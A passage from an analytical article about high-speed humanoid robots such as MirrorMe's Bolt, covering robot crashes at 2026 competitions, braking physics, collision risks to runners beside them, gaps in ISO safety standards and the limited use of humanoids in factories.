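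Black Panther X is probably the developers' best example, since it turns the team's experience with fast four-legged robots into a product for laboratories and classrooms. But it is only known to share a name and a general form with BP2, and it isn't clear whether the two have any components in common.

Design methods may transfer more easily than parts. Wang told investors in July that one modular architecture covers both industrial systems costing tens of thousands of yuan and teaching kits costing thousands, according to the *Economic Information Daily*. He also said monthly sales rose from several hundred units in April to more than a thousand in June. He apparently gave no breakdown by product, so it is unclear how many of those units were industrial robots and how many were the much cheaper teaching kits.

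Wang has also acknowledged that speed does little for a product. He told the Chinese business site 36Kr, in the interview that KrASIA translated, that "speed can be achieved in months", whereas factories and homes require stable products, manageable costs and a mature supply chain. MirrorMe therefore relies heavily on Kaierda, a maker of welding robots, for the reliability of Apollo, its main industrial product. Kaierda agreed to contribute its manufacturing system, supply chain and quality control.

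### Stopping, turning and avoiding obstacles

The robots at the August 2026 Games were much better at running than at stopping. On the opening day, most of the 100-metre runners hit the padded wall beyond the finish and one caught fire, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. In the weightlifting, another humanoid crashed into the judges' table. During preparations in Beijing, a Unitree H1 sprinted off course and crashed (Mullick, 2026, *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*).

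Matt Bundle, a biomechanics expert, told Reuters (via AsiaOne) that a good top speed is no use if the robot ends up "in a heap of broken bones because we can't stop". Parunchaya Jamkrajang would be more impressed by robots that turn better and make their own decisions. She said nobody had yet seen one run towards something, decide not to hit it and slow down.

The size of the stopping problem follows from Bolt's weight and speed. For a robot of mass $m$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$, the energy, distance and time are

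$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2, \qquad d = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad t = \frac{v}{a}$$

Braking from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, about twice the rate at which BP2 accelerates, would take Bolt 10 metres and 2 seconds. The table adds the distance covered if the robot needs 0.2 seconds to notice an obstacle and react:

| Speed of a 75 kg robot | Energy | Braking distance | Distance including reaction |
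|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 74 J | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| 3 m/s | 338 J | 0.9 m | 1.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 938 J | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 3,750 J | 10 m | 12 m |
| 14 m/s | 7,350 J | 19.6 m | 22.4 m |

Braking this hard is difficult on two legs. The ground has to push backwards with an average of 375 newtons, about half of Bolt's weight, so the soles need good grip. The robot also has to lean back by about 27 degrees and land each foot well ahead of its body, which is a very different gait from its sprint. As braking begins, it has to shed energy at 3,750 watts, more than twice the peak power of one of BP2's motors. That energy has to go back into the battery or turn into heat.

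Fast robots may still be able to learn to stop, despite the crashes. Timing ends at the finish line, so a team with limited time can't improve its result by training its robot to brake, and a padded wall is a simple substitute. Cassie stopped from about 4 metres per second in its Guinness record run, but nobody seems to have shown the same from 10 metres per second or more.

The criticism about turning is partly out of date, because Tiangong Ultra ran the bends in the 400 and 1,500 metres in Beijing. But running bends on a known track is far easier than swerving suddenly around a person, and no one has yet given a good answer to Jamkrajang's point about obstacles.

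### Running beside people

If Bolt hit a standing person of its own weight at 10 metres per second and the two stayed together, both would move off at 5 metres per second. The person's body and the robot would absorb half of the robot's kinetic energy, or 1,875 joules, which could easily kill the person.

An athlete running alongside Bolt is in less danger from the impact itself, because the two are moving at almost the same speed. Lanes on a standard track are 1.22 metres wide, which leaves roughly 0.7 metres between the robot's body and that of a runner in the next lane. If Bolt veers 5 degrees towards the runner, it drifts sideways at 0.87 metres per second and closes that gap in 0.8 seconds. The bump would be mild, but it could trip someone who is sprinting. An empty lane between them would give both more time to react, and the robot shouldn't run directly in front, where the athlete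 could fall over it.

Running on separate treadmills, as Bolt and Wang did in the launch video, avoids most of these problems. But a treadmill already sets the athlete's pace, so the robot would add little.

Emergency stops are another difficulty. Cutting the power to an industrial arm normally leaves it braked in place, but a humanoid falls over. At 10 metres per second, Bolt would travel about 4 metres while falling and then slide for another 10 if friction equalled half of its weight. This is further than it would travel in a controlled stop. A safe design would have to keep the balance controller running during an emergency, so the controller would have to be extremely reliable.

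Existing safety standards don't deal with this well. A study group of the engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most of them assume robots that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. ISO, the international standards body, went through its own standards in a proposal for a new one:

- ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that have to balance actively.
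- ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around.
- ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover actively balanced robots with legs or wheels, but only in industrial environments, and it is still a committee draft. A related ISO draft defines industrial environments as workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict public access. Novanta, which is taking part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard should arrive in about mid-2028.

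Neither ISO 10218-1 nor ISO 13482 would clearly apply to Bolt pacing an athlete. ISO 10218-1 is meant for industrial workplaces rather than running tracks, and its current edition, *Robotics* (2025), also excludes service robots that the public can reach. ISO 13482 is the closest match, but its 2014 edition excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and Bolt can reach 36 km/h. A training centre that wanted to use Bolt would have to do its own risk assessment.

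China is also writing standards for humanoids. Its industry ministry recently approved 274 industry standards, including some on humanoid training grounds and training data management, according to ITBear's *人形机器人概念早盘活跃 多只个股20CM涨停* (2026). These should help companies develop robots, but they don't cover running beside people.

### From sprinting to useful work

Many roboticists think running fast on a known course is far easier for a machine than folding laundry, according to Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and professor emeritus at MIT, made a similar point to Scientific American after the robot Lightning won the Beijing half-marathon in April. He said a robot's performance at one thing "fools us into thinking" it has a human's general competence. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026)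 reports that Lightning had a crew of handlers and ran a course mapped in advance.

The objection is strong. Running on a track suits training in simulation very well, because every step is much like the last, the surface is known and a single number measures success. Handling a shirt is harder to train for, because the shirt lies in a different heap each time, simulators model soft cloth poorly, and the robot has to work out what it is looking at before it can start.

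One humanoid at the Games played tennis against a person and anticipated unpredictable shots, which requires both fast movement and good perception. The match is evidence that athletic robots can do more than run in a straight line. AgiBot, whose robots won 18 gold medals, answers the complaint that the winners were built only to compete. All its entrants were production models, and it wants to bring their abilities into real settings, according to 雷峰网's *勇夺 18 块金牌*. X-Humanoid now wants to turn Tiangong Ultra into a worker, as Rochefort (2026) reported in *Après avoir dépassé Usain Bolt, l'humanoïde champion cherche un travail*. Both companies' plans are still mostly intentions.

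Few humanoids have gone to factories so far. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). Of these, 33.6% went to entertainment and 27% to research and data collection. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%, together about 3,900 robots.

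Unitree has had humanoids in car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said they do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. Gasgoo infers that less experienced companies are probably doing worse. That doesn't follow, because Unitree is best known for robots that move well, and a company that specialises in factory work could be ahead of it.

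Durability is a separate problem. In the *Beijing News* report *机器人运动会探营* (2026), Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robot maker Wujie Power, said that industrial arms run for tens of thousands of hours between faults, while a humanoid that reaches thousands is already doing very well. If both worked around the clock, a humanoid that failed every 2,000 hours would break down about four times a year, and an arm that failed every 30,000 hours would break down about once in three and a half years.

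Zhang also said that working day and night with a person's precision, pace and success rate remains a challenge. In June 2026 the Chinese government set a target of putting humanoids into routine use in a range of representative settings by the end of the year.

Sprinting does little to close the gap in durability, which is the main weakness of the Formula 1 argument when applied to factories. A 100-metre race can reveal a shin that snaps under load, but it lasts about ten seconds, too short to reveal a gearbox that wears out after 3,000 hours. Strong, fast joints could still help a working robot by giving it reserve torque to catch itself when it stumbles. MirrorMe could test that by pushing Bolt while it walks with a load and comparing its recovery with that of a slower humanoid.
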